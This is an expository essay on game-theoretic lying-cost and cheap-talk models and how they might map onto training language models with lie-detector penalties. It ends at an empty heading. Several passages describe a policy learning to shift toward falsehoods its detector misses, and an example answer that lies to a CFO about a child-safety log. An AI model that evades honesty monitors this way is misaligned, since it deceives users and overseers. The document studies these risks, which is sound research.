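# Do penalties for detected falsehoods make reports honest? Lying-cost models and the training of AI systems

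## What lies between talk that costs nothing and evidence that cannot be faked?

A lying-cost model is a model of communication in which one party knows something that another needs to know and can misstate it, but incurs a cost for doing so. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Lying-cost models fall between two older families of models. In one, words cost nothing and nobody can check them, and in the other, the informed party may keep quiet but cannot say anything false. Economists have applied lying-cost models to tax returns, earnings reports and stock analysts' recommendations. The same mathematics is now relevant to artificial intelligence, because researchers have begun to train language models using programs that flag false statements, and flagged statements receive lower scores.

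All of these models are built on the sender-receiver game. For example, a seller (the sender) knows the quality t of some goods, a number between 0 and 1 that economists call the seller's type. The buyer (the receiver) knows only that every value of t is equally likely. The seller makes a report, and the buyer hears it and then chooses an action a, the size of the order. The buyer's ideal order is t, and the buyer's loss is the squared error (a − t)². The seller would like a somewhat larger order, t + b, where b is called the bias, and the seller's loss is (a − t − b)². Both want larger orders for better goods, but they disagree about how large the orders should be.

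In an equilibrium of this game, the seller's report is the best one available given how the buyer responds, and the buyer's order is the best one given what the buyer infers from the report. The buyer makes that inference by Bayes' rule, based on how sellers of each quality actually report. An equilibrium buyer therefore knows the seller's bias and allows for it, but does not know t.

### Cheap talk

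Suppose first that the report is only words, with no penalty for lying. If the buyer took every report at face value, a seller with goods of quality 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6 and get the order the seller wants. Every other seller would inflate in the same way, so the buyer would have no reason to keep believing the reports, and honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. There is always, however, an equilibrium that economists call babbling, in which the seller gives the same report whatever the quality, the buyer ignores it and orders 0.5, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

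Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found a surprisingly wide range of outcomes between honesty and babbling. In equilibrium the seller in effect reports only which of several intervals the quality lies in. A fall 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the simplest case. Suppose the seller says "low" when the quality t is below some cutoff x and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low" the buyer orders the midpoint of the lower interval, x/2, and on hearing "high" the midpoint of the upper one, (1 + x)/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, or sellers just to one side of it would switch. With squared losses, this seller is indifferent when their ideal order, x + b, lies halfway between the buyer's two orders. Solving gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

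With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two orders are 0.15 and 0.65. A seller with goods of quality 0.25 would like an order of 0.35. Saying "high" would bring an order that is 0.30 too large, while saying "low" brings one that is only 0.20 too small. The vagueness of "high" therefore keeps the seller from exaggerating, and the seller truthfully says "low".

A smaller bias allows finer reports. The same indifference must hold at each boundary between two intervals, so the two neighbouring midpoints must average to the boundary plus b. If the intervals were equally long, their midpoints would average to the boundary. Raising that average by b means raising the upper midpoint by 2b, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Since the lengths must add up to 1, the first of N intervals has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which is positive only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals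 therefore need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12, and four need one below 1/24. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) computed the largest possible number of intervals at four levels of bias, as a benchmark for language models. The table shows their counts beside the lengths of the shortest and longest intervals that the formula implies. The shortest interval covers the lowest qualities and the longest covers the highest.

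| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Shortest interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.740 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Once b reaches 1/4, only babbling is left. A job applicant who tells a firm "I am a good worker" is in this position, because every applicant would say so. The exact thresholds apply when all qualities are equally likely and losses are squared, but Crawford and Sobel proved the interval structure under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

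The seller loses from this too. With b = 0.1 and two intervals, the buyer's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 under babbling and zero under full honesty. The seller's average loss is the buyer's plus b², or about 0.041. If the seller had to tell the truth, it would be 0.01. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, makes the same point for a wide class of cheap-talk games: before learning the quality, the sender too would prefer a fully informed receiver to any equilibrium. So a seller would gain from a device that made lying impossible, or at least expensive, if the buyer knew about it.

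Cheap-talk models also don't establish whether sellers exaggerate, because nothing in them ties words to their dictionary meanings. If sellers swap "low" and "high" throughout and the buyer swaps the interpretation too, the result is another equilibrium with the same orders. Sobel shows that one can describe any informative equilibrium of such a game as full of lies, and that in Crawford and Sobel's game one can equally describe it as one in which every seller tells the truth in the form "my quality lies between 0.3 and 1". Fixing what the words mean requires a further assumption. Kartik and Sobel, whose result Sobel reports, required that better goods never bring a lower claim and that higher claims never bring a smaller order. After they repeatedly eliminated strategies that could never do better than some alternative, only the highest claims remained in use. This is exaggeration of a kind,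 but it results from the added restrictions, not from any cost of lying.

### Verifiable disclosure

Now suppose the seller cannot say anything false but is free to say little. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered facts that a third party can check afterwards at no expense, such as the weight of a diamond. A seller can guarantee such a statement, and buyers will treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" cannot be checked this way, because nobody can say precisely what "best" means.

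When a seller always wants a larger order (a bias of 1 or more in the running case), cheap talk conveys nothing. If sellers of every quality keep quiet, the buyer assumes the average, 0.5. Sellers with better goods than that gain by producing the proof, so they produce it. Only sellers below 0.5 then stay silent, and the buyer lowers the estimate for a silent seller to 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now produce their proof too, and the estimate drops to 0.125. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until the buyer takes silence to mean the worst possible goods.

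Half-truths unravel as well. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer assumes the worst that the statement allows. The seller foresees this and can do no better than disclose the exact number.

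*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion with an argument that does not depend on the order in which sellers drop out. In its model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so the buyer's estimate of the product's quality is never lower than the data justify. A buyer who draws correct inferences makes estimates that average out to the true average quality, so if none is too low, none can be too high. Every salesman therefore discloses everything relevant to the purchase, and the buyer treats anything withheld with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

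The argument is powerful, but it depends on several assumptions. Milgrom states explicitly that the buyer must be able to detect concealment, which amounts to checking the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer cannot tell whether the seller had any information, silence may be innocent, and Sobel notes that partial disclosure can then be the only equilibrium. The buyer's attention also matters. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported.

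The theories of cheap talk and verifiable disclosure differ most when conflicts of interest are large. A very biased seller conveys nothing to a buyer through cheap talk, but reveals all the seller's information under verifiable disclosure. Real reports presumably fall between the two, since people sometimes misstate checkable facts and are sometimes caught.

### Lying costs

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the ends of a single scale. The seller may claim any quality m, but a claim that departs from the true quality t costs kC(m, t), for example k(m − t)². C is lowest at the truth, and each further step away from it adds more cost than the last. The number k measures how costly lying is. When k = 0, the game is cheap talk. As k grows without limit, false claims disappear, and if the seller may also be vague or silent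 at no cost, the game approaches verifiable disclosure. Sobel writes the disclosure game in much the same way, with a fixed cost K for any false statement, so large that no sender would ever lie.

Under cheap talk, every seller can claim "0.8" equally easily. With the squared cost, that claim costs 0.01k for a seller whose goods are worth 0.7 and 0.36k for a seller whose goods are worth 0.2. A high claim can now carry information because it costs more for sellers with worse goods, much as an employer can learn something from a degree if weaker students find it harder to earn. The words "low" and "high" are also no longer interchangeable, because a false statement costs more than a true one, and exaggeration can be measured within the theory. Kartik finds that almost every seller exaggerates and that the buyer expects this and discounts the claims.

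Kartik names three sources of such costs. Someone may verify the facts afterwards and punish a misstatement, as tax authorities do when they audit returns at random. Falsifying may take work, as when a manager spends time and money manipulating accounts to report higher profits. And people may simply dislike lying, as laboratory experiments suggest many do even when no one could hold them to account. Using a single symbol, k, for all three hides a difference between them. A forger bears the effort of falsifying accounts, and any guilt about it, whether or not anyone checks them, but an audit penalty falls only on those the auditor catches. Kartik's formula can still represent an audit penalty, for instance one that rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie, but the chance of detection then has to stay fixed.

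### Lying and deceiving

Sobel distinguishes lying from deception. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that is false as far as the sender knows. It is true if the accepted meaning includes the real state of affairs, and it is the whole truth if the meaning includes nothing else. These definitions don't depend on how the listener interprets the message. A seller who exaggerates has therefore lied even if the buyer marks down every claim by the right amount and reaches the right estimate, though the buyer has not been deceived.

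Deception lies between talk that costs nothing and evidence that cannot be faked. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Sobel makes "closer" precise: the beliefs after the deceptive message are a blend of the beliefs after the better message and some other beliefs that rule out the truth. This definition compares the receiver's beliefs with those the sender could have produced, not with what the receiver believed beforehand. A receiver who ignores everything the sender says therefore cannot be deceived.

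Lies that deceive no one are fairly common. If every seller with goods of quality 0.5 claims 0.6, and the buyer subtracts 0.1, the claim is what people call puffery. A seller can also deceive without lying, by mentioning only the goods' strong points to a buyer who does not suspect that there are weak ones.

Deception can also survive in equilibrium, even though buyers there reason perfectly. Suppose products are equally likely to be good or bad, sellers of good ones always say "good", and sellers of bad ones say "good" half the time. A buyer who hears "good" correctly puts the chance of good quality at two thirds. The buyer is right on average, but a seller of a bad product who says "good" has still deceived this buyer, because saying "bad" would have revealed the truth.

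Sobel's definition of a lie leaves out the intention to deceive, which many philosophers would include. In support, Sobel cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight short stories. Whether people called a statement a lie depended most on whether the speaker believed it to be false, and less on whether the speaker intended to deceive.

### Training a language model by reward

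The informed party may also be a machine. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give the examples of sales assistants optimised for purchases and recommender systems optimised for engagement, both of which draw on information that the user does not see. How such a system reports depends largely on its training, and research on training uses different terms.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the policy's answers and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Programmers used to write the scoring rule by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces that rule with a learned model of people's preferences. People choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and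 developers fit a reward model to the choices. They usually assume that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the answers' rewards. An answer whose reward is one point higher than the other's is then chosen about 73 percent of the time.

People can only reward what they can see, so if a false answer looks better to them than a true one, the reward model will score it higher and training will make false answers more common. A detector, which is any procedure that flags a statement as false, could catch falsehoods that people miss. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built theirs from a simple statistical classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Its true positive rate is the share of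 falsehoods it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of true statements it flags by mistake. A single threshold sets both rates, and when Cundy and Gleave loosened it from almost no false alarms to a false positive rate of 25 percent, the true positive rate rose from about 35 percent to 99.8 percent.

A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector fires. Cundy and Gleave used the detector one step earlier, when people label the pairs of answers. A flagged answer goes to a more careful and more expensive reviewer, who marks it down if it is false. Cundy and Gleave call an answer "deceptive" when it contradicts facts stated earlier in the conversation. In one example, the prompt includes a log showing that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the answer to the chief financial officer denies that anything unusual happened. That answer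 is a lie in Sobel's terms, but a misleading selection of true facts would not meet Cundy and Gleave's definition of "deceptive".

Most training of this kind also includes a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Training maximises R − β·KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on distance from the reference model, not on whether an answer is true, so its resemblance to a lying cost is incidental. It discourages falsehoods to the extent that the reference model was honest.

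Finally, the source of the answers matters. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy produces several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Because the policy learns from its own answers, training can reach answers that nobody wrote in advance, including false ones that the detector misses. DPO (direct preference optimization) uses a fixed set of answer pairs and raises the probability of the chosen answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The policy generates no answers during this training, so it has much less chance to find a new kind of falsehood.

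The two literatures can be connected by treating the policy as the sender and the expected penalty pF as the cost of lying, where p is the probability that the detector catches a falsehood and F is the penalty that follows. If this mapping holds, training should produce bounded exaggeration that an alert listener can discount, and raising pF should reduce it. But in Kartik's model the cost depends only on the claim and the truth, so the seller cannot lower it by rewording a false claim. A policy under training may be able to lower its expected penalty through wording, by moving towards falsehoods for which p is low. Does a penalty on caught falsehoods act like a lying cost, or does it mainly teach a model which falsehoods go uncaught?

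## How much do senders exaggerate when lying is costly?

To tell whether a penalty on caught falsehoods acts like a lying cost, we need to know what a lying cost does to reports, which Kartik works out in detail. In the seller and buyer example with the squared lying cost, when a seller with goods of quality t claims m and receives an order a, the seller's loss is now (a − t − b)² + k(m − t)². The first part depends on the order, and the second is the lying cost. The buyer knows both k and b.

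Kartik proves the main results without these exact squares, as long as preferences and the lying cost keep the same general shape and the seller's ideal order exceeds the buyer's at every quality. The cost attaches to the claim itself, whereas *Truth and Deception* (2026) compares costs of lying with costs of deceiving. Kartik also assumes a rich language, in which a seller can make the same claim in many ways ("my quality is 0.8", "you should believe that my quality is 0.8") at the same cost. This assumption matters when the lying cost is low.

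### Why honesty breaks down

Suppose that every seller tells the truth and the buyer takes every claim at face value. Let b be 0.25 and k be 1. A seller who adds 0.01 to the claim gets an order 0.01 closer to the ideal one, which cuts the first part of the loss from 0.0625 to 0.0576. The lie costs only 0.0001. Raising k does not remove the temptation. A small exaggeration d brings a gain of about 2bd and costs kd², and the square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself, so some lie is always small enough to pay. (A cost that climbs steeply from the first false step could change this.)

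Against a trusting buyer, the seller's best exaggeration is b/(1 + k), or 0.125 here. A buyer who foresees this subtracts 0.125 from every claim. The seller then needs a larger lie to get the same order, and the best exaggeration rises to 0.1875. If the buyer subtracts 0.1875 instead, the best exaggeration rises to 0.219, then to 0.234, and eventually settles at b/k, or 0.25, where it equals the buyer's discount. The buyer then orders exactly t, just as a trusting buyer would from an honest seller, so the seller bears the cost of lying without getting a larger order.

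This simple account leaves out the ends of the scale. A seller with the worst possible goods cannot be mistaken for anyone worse, so he has no reason to lie. A seller with perfect goods would have to claim more than 1, which is impossible. Kartik's analysis covers both cases.

### The size of the lie

A seller separates if the claim reveals the quality exactly, and sellers pool if goods of different qualities come with the same message. Let m(t) be the claim that a separating seller of quality t makes. The buyer knows this rule and reads it backwards. A seller who makes the claim that belongs to a slightly better seller, of quality t + ε, therefore gets an order larger by ε, which is worth about 2bε. The claim itself has to rise by m′(t)ε, where m′(t) is the slope of the rule, and this adds about 2k(m − t)m′(t)ε to the cost of lying. In equilibrium no seller gains by moving up or down a little,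 so the two amounts must be equal:

m′(t) = b / (k(m − t)).

Kartik's general equation has the same structure. The numerator is the seller's marginal benefit from seeming better, and the denominator is the marginal cost of claiming more. If better sellers make higher claims, the slope is positive, so m must exceed t. Every separating seller exaggerates, except possibly the one with the lowest t.

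The equation is easier to solve the other way round, with the claim as the starting point. When the claim rises by one unit, the quality behind it rises by k(m − t)/b units, so exaggeration grows by 1 − k(m − t)/b. Growth is fast while exaggeration is small and stops as it approaches b/k. Kartik sets m(0) = 0, so that the worst seller tells the truth, which is the cheapest way for sellers to separate. The solution is then

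m − t = (b/k)(1 − exp(−km/b)).

With b = 0.25 and k = 1, a seller who claims 0.5 exaggerates by 0.25 × (1 − exp(−2)), or 0.216. The goods are worth 0.284, and the buyer orders that amount. Separating sellers never exaggerate by more than b/k, which is 0.25 here and 0.0625 if k rises to 4.

That seller would like an order of 0.534 and may well be unhappy with the outcome, but honesty would be worse. A buyer who hears "0.284" infers goods worth 0.114, because sellers with goods of that quality normally claim 0.284. The seller's loss would then be 0.176, compared with 0.109 from claiming 0.5. Claiming 0.6 would bring an order of 0.373, but the higher cost of lying would raise the total loss to 0.126. Kartik compares this waste with job-market models in which people pay for schooling that teaches them nothing, because employers would otherwise think less of them.

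The same reasoning applies to stock analysts whose firms also underwrite securities for the companies they cover. That business gives the analysts a reason to overrate the stock, and k reflects how much their pay or reputation depends on accuracy. Kartik's model predicts that tying pay more closely to accuracy would reduce the exaggeration without eliminating it.

### Why the top of the scale fills up

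If every seller separated, each would have to claim more than the truth, and m(t) would reach 1, the highest possible claim, before quality reached 1. With b = 0.25 and k = 1, this happens at a quality of 0.755. Sellers with better goods could not distinguish themselves with a higher claim. Kartik proves that full separation with claims that rise with quality is impossible however large k is, provided that telling the truth minimizes the best seller's lying cost.

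Pooling begins below 0.755. If only sellers above 0.755 claimed 1, they would get an order of 0.877, the group's average. A seller just below 0.755 already claims almost 1 but gets an order of only 0.755. Raising the claim slightly to 1 would increase the order by 0.12, so this seller would join the group, as would others further down. As they join, the group's average falls until some seller is indifferent between joining and separating.

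For k = 1, a seller with goods worth 0.6605 is indifferent between separating and claiming 1. If the seller separates, they claim 0.904, receive an order of 0.6605, and lose 0.0625 from the order and 0.0592 from the lie. Claiming 1 brings an order of 0.830, much closer to the seller's ideal of 0.911. This cuts the loss from the order to 0.0064 but raises the loss from the lie to 0.1152. The total loss is 0.122 either way. Sellers with worse goods separate, and all those with better goods claim 1. Kartik calls this pattern LSHP, for "low types separate and high types pool".

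No seller claims anything between 0.904 and 1. The equilibrium holds only if the buyer's reaction to such a claim gives sellers no reason to make it. In Kartik's construction, the buyer responds as if the goods were worth 0.6605, so a claim of 0.95 would carry a higher lying cost than one of 0.904 and bring the same order.

Sellers in the pool can exaggerate by more than b/k. The seller at the cutoff exaggerates by 0.243 when separating and by 0.339, which is above b/k, when pooling. Within the pool, exaggeration shrinks as quality rises, and a seller with perfect goods tells the truth. The indifference condition still implies that, as long as some sellers separate, nobody exaggerates by more than about 1.62 times b/k. With k = 4, separation ends at 0.903, separating sellers exaggerate by less than 0.0625, and the largest lie in the pool is 0.097.

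Kartik selects these equilibria with a test, adapted from Bernheim and Severinov, of how the buyer interprets unexpected claims, but does not show that they are the only equilibria. In the test, a higher claim must never bring a smaller order, and the buyer must attribute an unexpected claim to the type of seller who would be willing to make it under the widest range of responses. Only LSHP equilibria pass, apart from differences in what the seller at the cutoff does, and at least one always passes. When b is 0.25 or more and losses are squared, all LSHP equilibria have the same cutoff, so they all give the figures reported here.

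### What a higher cost buys

Cheap talk conveys no information at b = 0.25. The table uses Kartik's conditions to show how outcomes at that bias change as the cost of lying rises. The losses are averages over all qualities, and the seller's total includes the cost of lying.

| Lying cost k | Ceiling b/k for separating sellers | Quality at which separation ends | Buyer's average loss | Seller's average cost of lying | Seller's average total loss |
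|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | none | no separation | 0.083 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.123 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.903 | below 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.980 | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.066 |

At k = 1, the buyer's loss has already fallen by 96 percent, even though a third of sellers still pool and nearly all the others lie by a wide margin. How much sellers lie is therefore a poor measure of how much an alert buyer learns.

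As k grows, the amount that sellers spend on lying first rises and then falls. When k is small, even huge lies cost little, and when k is large, sellers tell only small ones. A separating seller never spends more than b²/k. The seller's total loss falls with each increase in k in the table, towards the 0.0625 that a seller bound to tell the truth would bear. Society loses the effort that a seller puts into forging accounts, but a fine transfers money to somebody else.

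The seller gains in this way only if the cost depends on the truth. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studies a seller who can publicly destroy money, which costs the same whatever the quality of the goods. Burning money can also reveal quality fully. In the running example, a seller of quality t would burn 2bt, and the cost of burning slightly more would just offset the benefit of seeming slightly better. But with b = 0.25, the average seller would burn 0.25 and lose 0.3125 in total, more than twice the loss from conveying nothing. When the seller can burn only a little money, the outcomes are close to those of cheap talk.

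Lying costs also affect whether a buyer should ask for a report at all. The buyer could instead delegate, letting the seller choose the order and accepting a loss of b². Kartik takes up an argument by Dessein, who showed that in the uniform case with squared losses, delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk could convey anything. With b = 0.1, the buyer loses 0.01 by delegating and about 0.031 under the best cheap talk. If lying carries a cost of k = 1, the buyer loses only about 0.0002 by listening. In Kartik's numerical results, listening beats delegation at every bias once k reaches 1/4, and there is a proof for biases below 3/16.

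### When the cost is very small or very large

As k grows, reports approach honesty in every equilibrium, not just in LSHP equilibria. A seller can gain only a finite amount by misleading the buyer, so a high enough k makes any lie of a given size unprofitable. The pool at the top shrinks towards nothing but never disappears.

As k falls to zero, separation disappears and almost every seller claims the maximum. The rich language now matters, because sellers who all claim 1 can still sort themselves by how they phrase it. At b = 0.1, for example, the cheap-talk division at a quality of 0.3 is still an equilibrium if k is no more than 0.0075. Every seller claims perfect quality, but those below 0.3 phrase the claim one way and those above 0.3 phrase it another, so only the phrasing carries information.

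A tiny lying cost therefore does not restore honesty, but it rules out some bad outcomes. For small enough k, every LSHP equilibrium has as many pools as the most informative cheap talk equilibrium, so babbling is ruled out at b = 0.1. When k is about 0.22 or higher, an equilibrium with a single pool is possible at that bias, and most sellers are below the pool and separate.

*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about small lying costs by measuring them from a reference point that only the seller knows. For example, an analyst may find it costly to depart from the output of a proprietary valuation model that investors cannot see. When reference points are private, small costs can bring communication close to full revelation, although a cost of exactly zero still gives cheap talk. Small costs can also pull reports towards an inaccurate reference point. Kartik's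 limit therefore depends on the buyer knowing which claim would cost a seller of each quality least.

### Silence and vague claims

So far the seller has had to name a number. Kartik also considers letting sellers who always want a larger order (b of 1 or more) stay silent, at the same cost as telling the truth. The earlier equilibria survive because the buyer takes silence as a sign of the worst possible goods. Telling the truth therefore never brings a smaller order than silence, so no seller gains by staying silent.

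Vague claims work similarly. In Kartik's model, a claim such as "between 0.5 and 0.9" can carry no penalty if it is true. If it is false, one natural choice is to base the penalty on the distance from the truth to the nearest point in the range. The buyer responds as if the seller had named the lowest number in the range. With b = 1 and k = 4, which again makes b/k 0.25, a buyer who hears "between 0.5 and 0.9" infers goods worth 0.284. A seller whose goods are worth less than 0.5 faces the same penalty for this claim as for saying "0.5" and gets the same order. A seller whose goods are worth an amount within the range could state the exact value without penalty and do at least as well.

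This extension connects the two older theories at a bias where their predictions are opposite. With b = 1, all sellers claim the maximum and the buyer learns nothing as long as k is 0.75 or less. Above 0.75, the worst sellers begin to make distinct claims that reveal their quality. As k grows, the cutoff below which sellers do this rises towards 1, and claims fall towards the truth. In the limit the buyer learns everything, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. But this equilibrium requires the buyer to assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Kartik notes another equilibrium, in which all sellers stay silent and the buyer ignores any claim, although standard tests of the buyer's beliefs reject it.

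### A scale without a top

The pool exists because the scale has an upper limit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, remove that limit and find that full separation becomes possible for any positive k. Their example has squared losses, qualities from 0 upwards and the same equation for m′(t). Exaggeration is zero at the lowest quality and rises towards b/k without reaching it. Because there is always a higher claim available, sellers of different quality can make different claims, and the buyer can infer the quality from each claim.

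Sellers can exaggerate heavily and still leave an alert buyer fully informed. With b = 0.25 and k = 0.01, most sellers overstate quality by nearly 25 units, yet the buyer learns the exact quality. If k falls to zero, full revelation is no longer possible, and sellers can again do no better than report broad intervals. Any positive lying cost, however small, is enough to make claims reveal the true quality, provided that sellers have room to inflate them.

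Whether the bounded or unbounded version applies depends on the subject. Kartik and colleagues treat a share price forecast as having no natural ceiling, whereas an expert advising on how to divide a fixed budget between an army and an air force reports on a bounded scale. The two versions differ less when the scale is long. With b = 0.25 and k = 1, the pool covers about 0.34 units of quality whether the scale ends at 1 or at 10, and on the longer scale that is about 3 percent of sellers.

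### Credulous listeners

An alert buyer is not systematically fooled in any of these equilibria. The remaining errors occur in the pool. In the k = 1 example, goods worth 0.67 and perfect goods both bring an order of 0.83, so the buyer overestimates the first and underestimates the second, and the errors average out. A credulous buyer takes claims literally and is fooled by exaggeration. When the seller whose goods are worth 0.284 claims "0.5", this buyer orders 0.5.

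A seller's belief that some buyers are credulous also changes what the seller says, even if lying carries no penalty and no such buyers exist. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer is credulous with probability q and otherwise alert. The seller's expected loss is (1 − q)(a − t − b)² + q(m − t − b)², where a is the alert buyer's order. Dividing by 1 − q leaves the ordinary loss plus k(m − t − b)², with k = q/(1 − q). This extra term has the form of a lying cost. The weight k is 1 if the seller thinks half of buyers are credulous, and 0.25 if the seller thinks one in five is.

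The seller holds back because a credulous buyer who hears an enormous claim orders more than even the seller wants. The cost is therefore lowest at a claim of t + b, not at the truth, and the seller would exaggerate by b even if every alert buyer already knew the quality. On an unbounded scale, Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the total exaggeration is b/q. With b = 0.25, that is 0.5 when half of buyers are credulous and 2.5 when a tenth are.

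Alert buyers subtract b/q and order correctly, while credulous ones order too much by the full b/q. So the rarer credulous buyers are, the worse each of them fares. In the example, a fall in their share from a half to a tenth raises the squared error of each from 0.25 to 6.25, and even the average over all buyers rises, from 0.125 to 0.625. A campaign that made most buyers sceptical would hurt those whom it failed to reach. (On a scale that ends at 1, the damage is smaller because claims cannot rise beyond it.)

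A seller facing one buyer of unknown type loses b²(1/q − 1), which grows without limit as credulous buyers become rarer. But a seller who addresses a crowd and cares only about its average order loses nothing. If half the crowd is credulous, the seller claims t + 0.5. The credulous buyers order t + 0.5 and the alert ones order t, so the average order is t + 0.25, which is exactly what the seller wanted.

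Kartik and colleagues use this second case to explain why regulators might force investment banks to separate research from deal-making. In the standard cheap-talk model, a bank would choose to separate them, because its bias only makes its advice less informative. If some investors are credulous, however, the bank can profit from its bias and may keep it. Forced separation would then protect the credulous investors without affecting the alert ones, who decode the advice anyway.

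### Rival senders

A buyer who cannot check a seller's claim might ask the seller's competitor. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies two senders who both know the facts and want opposite decisions, and whose lying costs rise with the size of the lie. The receiver now has a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to approve a project. Approval is right if the project's value is zero or more, and wrong otherwise.

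In Vaccari's introductory example, approval is worth 1 to the first sender and costs the second sender 1, and a lie costs the distance between the report and the true value. The receiver averages the two reports and approves if the average is not negative. Suppose the true value is 1/2. If the first sender reports it truthfully, the second would have to report less than −1/2 to cause a rejection. That is a lie of more than 1, which costs more than the rejection is worth. Both senders therefore tell the truth, as they do at every value further from zero.

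When the value is 1/4, a sender can gain by lying. If the first sender is honest, the second gains by reporting slightly less than −1/4. If the first expects that, it gains by exaggerating upwards to block the lie. A large enough exaggeration makes the second sender tell the truth, but then the first has no reason to exaggerate, so in equilibrium both must randomise. Each sender tells the truth half the time. When lying, the first reports a number drawn uniformly from 1/4 to 3/4, and the second reports one drawn uniformly from −3/4 to −1/4. The receiver wrongly rejects the project with probability 3/8.

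A buyer can work out the truth from a single seller's report because the seller exaggerates by a fixed rule, but no fixed discount recovers the truth from two rivals who randomise. Vaccari shows that the two senders never both report honestly in equilibrium. They also never babble, meaning send reports that carry no information, because a sender whom the receiver ignores would save the cost of lying by telling the truth. Some equilibria always lead to the right decision, but they require the receiver to hold strange beliefs. In one of them, the first sender reports 1 for every value between 0 and 1, and the second is always truthful. If both were to report 0.3, the receiver would have to reject the project, even though the second sender reports 0.3 only when it is true. These equilibria fail if the receiver has even a tiny chance of misreading a report.

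The yes-or-no decision matters here. Vaccari cites a model by Emons and Fluet in which the receiver can instead choose any number, as the buyer does when deciding on an order. The two senders exaggerate in opposite directions by predictable amounts, so the receiver can work out the truth.

Whether the second sender's report helps depends on how sceptical the receiver is. In the same example, suppose the first sender reports alone and the receiver is as trusting as equilibrium permits. The sender then reports 1/2 for every value between −1/2 and 1/2, and the receiver always approves. If projects worth −1/4 and 1/4 are equally common, the receiver errs half the time, compared with 3/8 of the time when the second sender also reports. A very sceptical receiver never errs, even with only one sender. Such a receiver approves only reports of at least 1, and for anyone with a bad project, the lying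 cost of such a report would exceed the gain from approval.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, confirm that the comparison depends on which equilibrium one assumes. They apply the same rule for choosing equilibria to both settings, which prevents the receiver from interpreting a frequently used report more favourably than the reports right next to it. With a single sender, this rule selects the least informative outcome. Compared with that outcome, adding a second sender with opposite interests improves the receiver's decisions if the second sender's cost of lying is high enough. As that cost rises, the second sender causes fewer mistakes and still restrains the first. However, adding the second sender can lower the players' combined welfare, because a lone sender sometimes persuades the receiver to make a decision that benefits the sender more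 than it harms the receiver.

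## When does a penalty on caught falsehoods work as a lying cost?

Kartik's seller faces a lying cost that the model simply assumes. A regulator or a developer has to build one, out of some way of catching falsehoods and some penalty for those it catches. If a seller with goods of quality t claims m, the expected penalty is

p(m, t) · F(m, t),

since both the chance of detection and the penalty may vary with the claim and with the truth. The bias b is 0.25 in what follows unless another value appears.

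### A fine that reproduces Kartik's cost

As Kartik notes, a steeply rising audit penalty can act as a lying cost if the chance of detection is fixed. In the running example, suppose an auditor checks every claim with the same probability p and fines an exaggerating seller f(m − t)². The seller's expected fine is then pf(m − t)², which is Kartik's squared cost with k = pf. Checking half of all claims with f = 2 gives k = 1, as does checking a tenth of them with f = 10.

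Such a fine barely penalizes the smallest lies, so some exaggeration always remains. Kartik's assumptions guarantee that the penalty has this shape, because the lying cost is a smooth function of the claim and is lowest at the truth, so it must be flat there. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) uses the same property. In its model, bidders report their valuations before an auction, and all those with valuations above a certain level claim exactly that level. The proof that they still do this under a small lying cost uses the flatness near the truth to keep the cost of understating below what these bidders gain.

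### Penalties that make honesty possible

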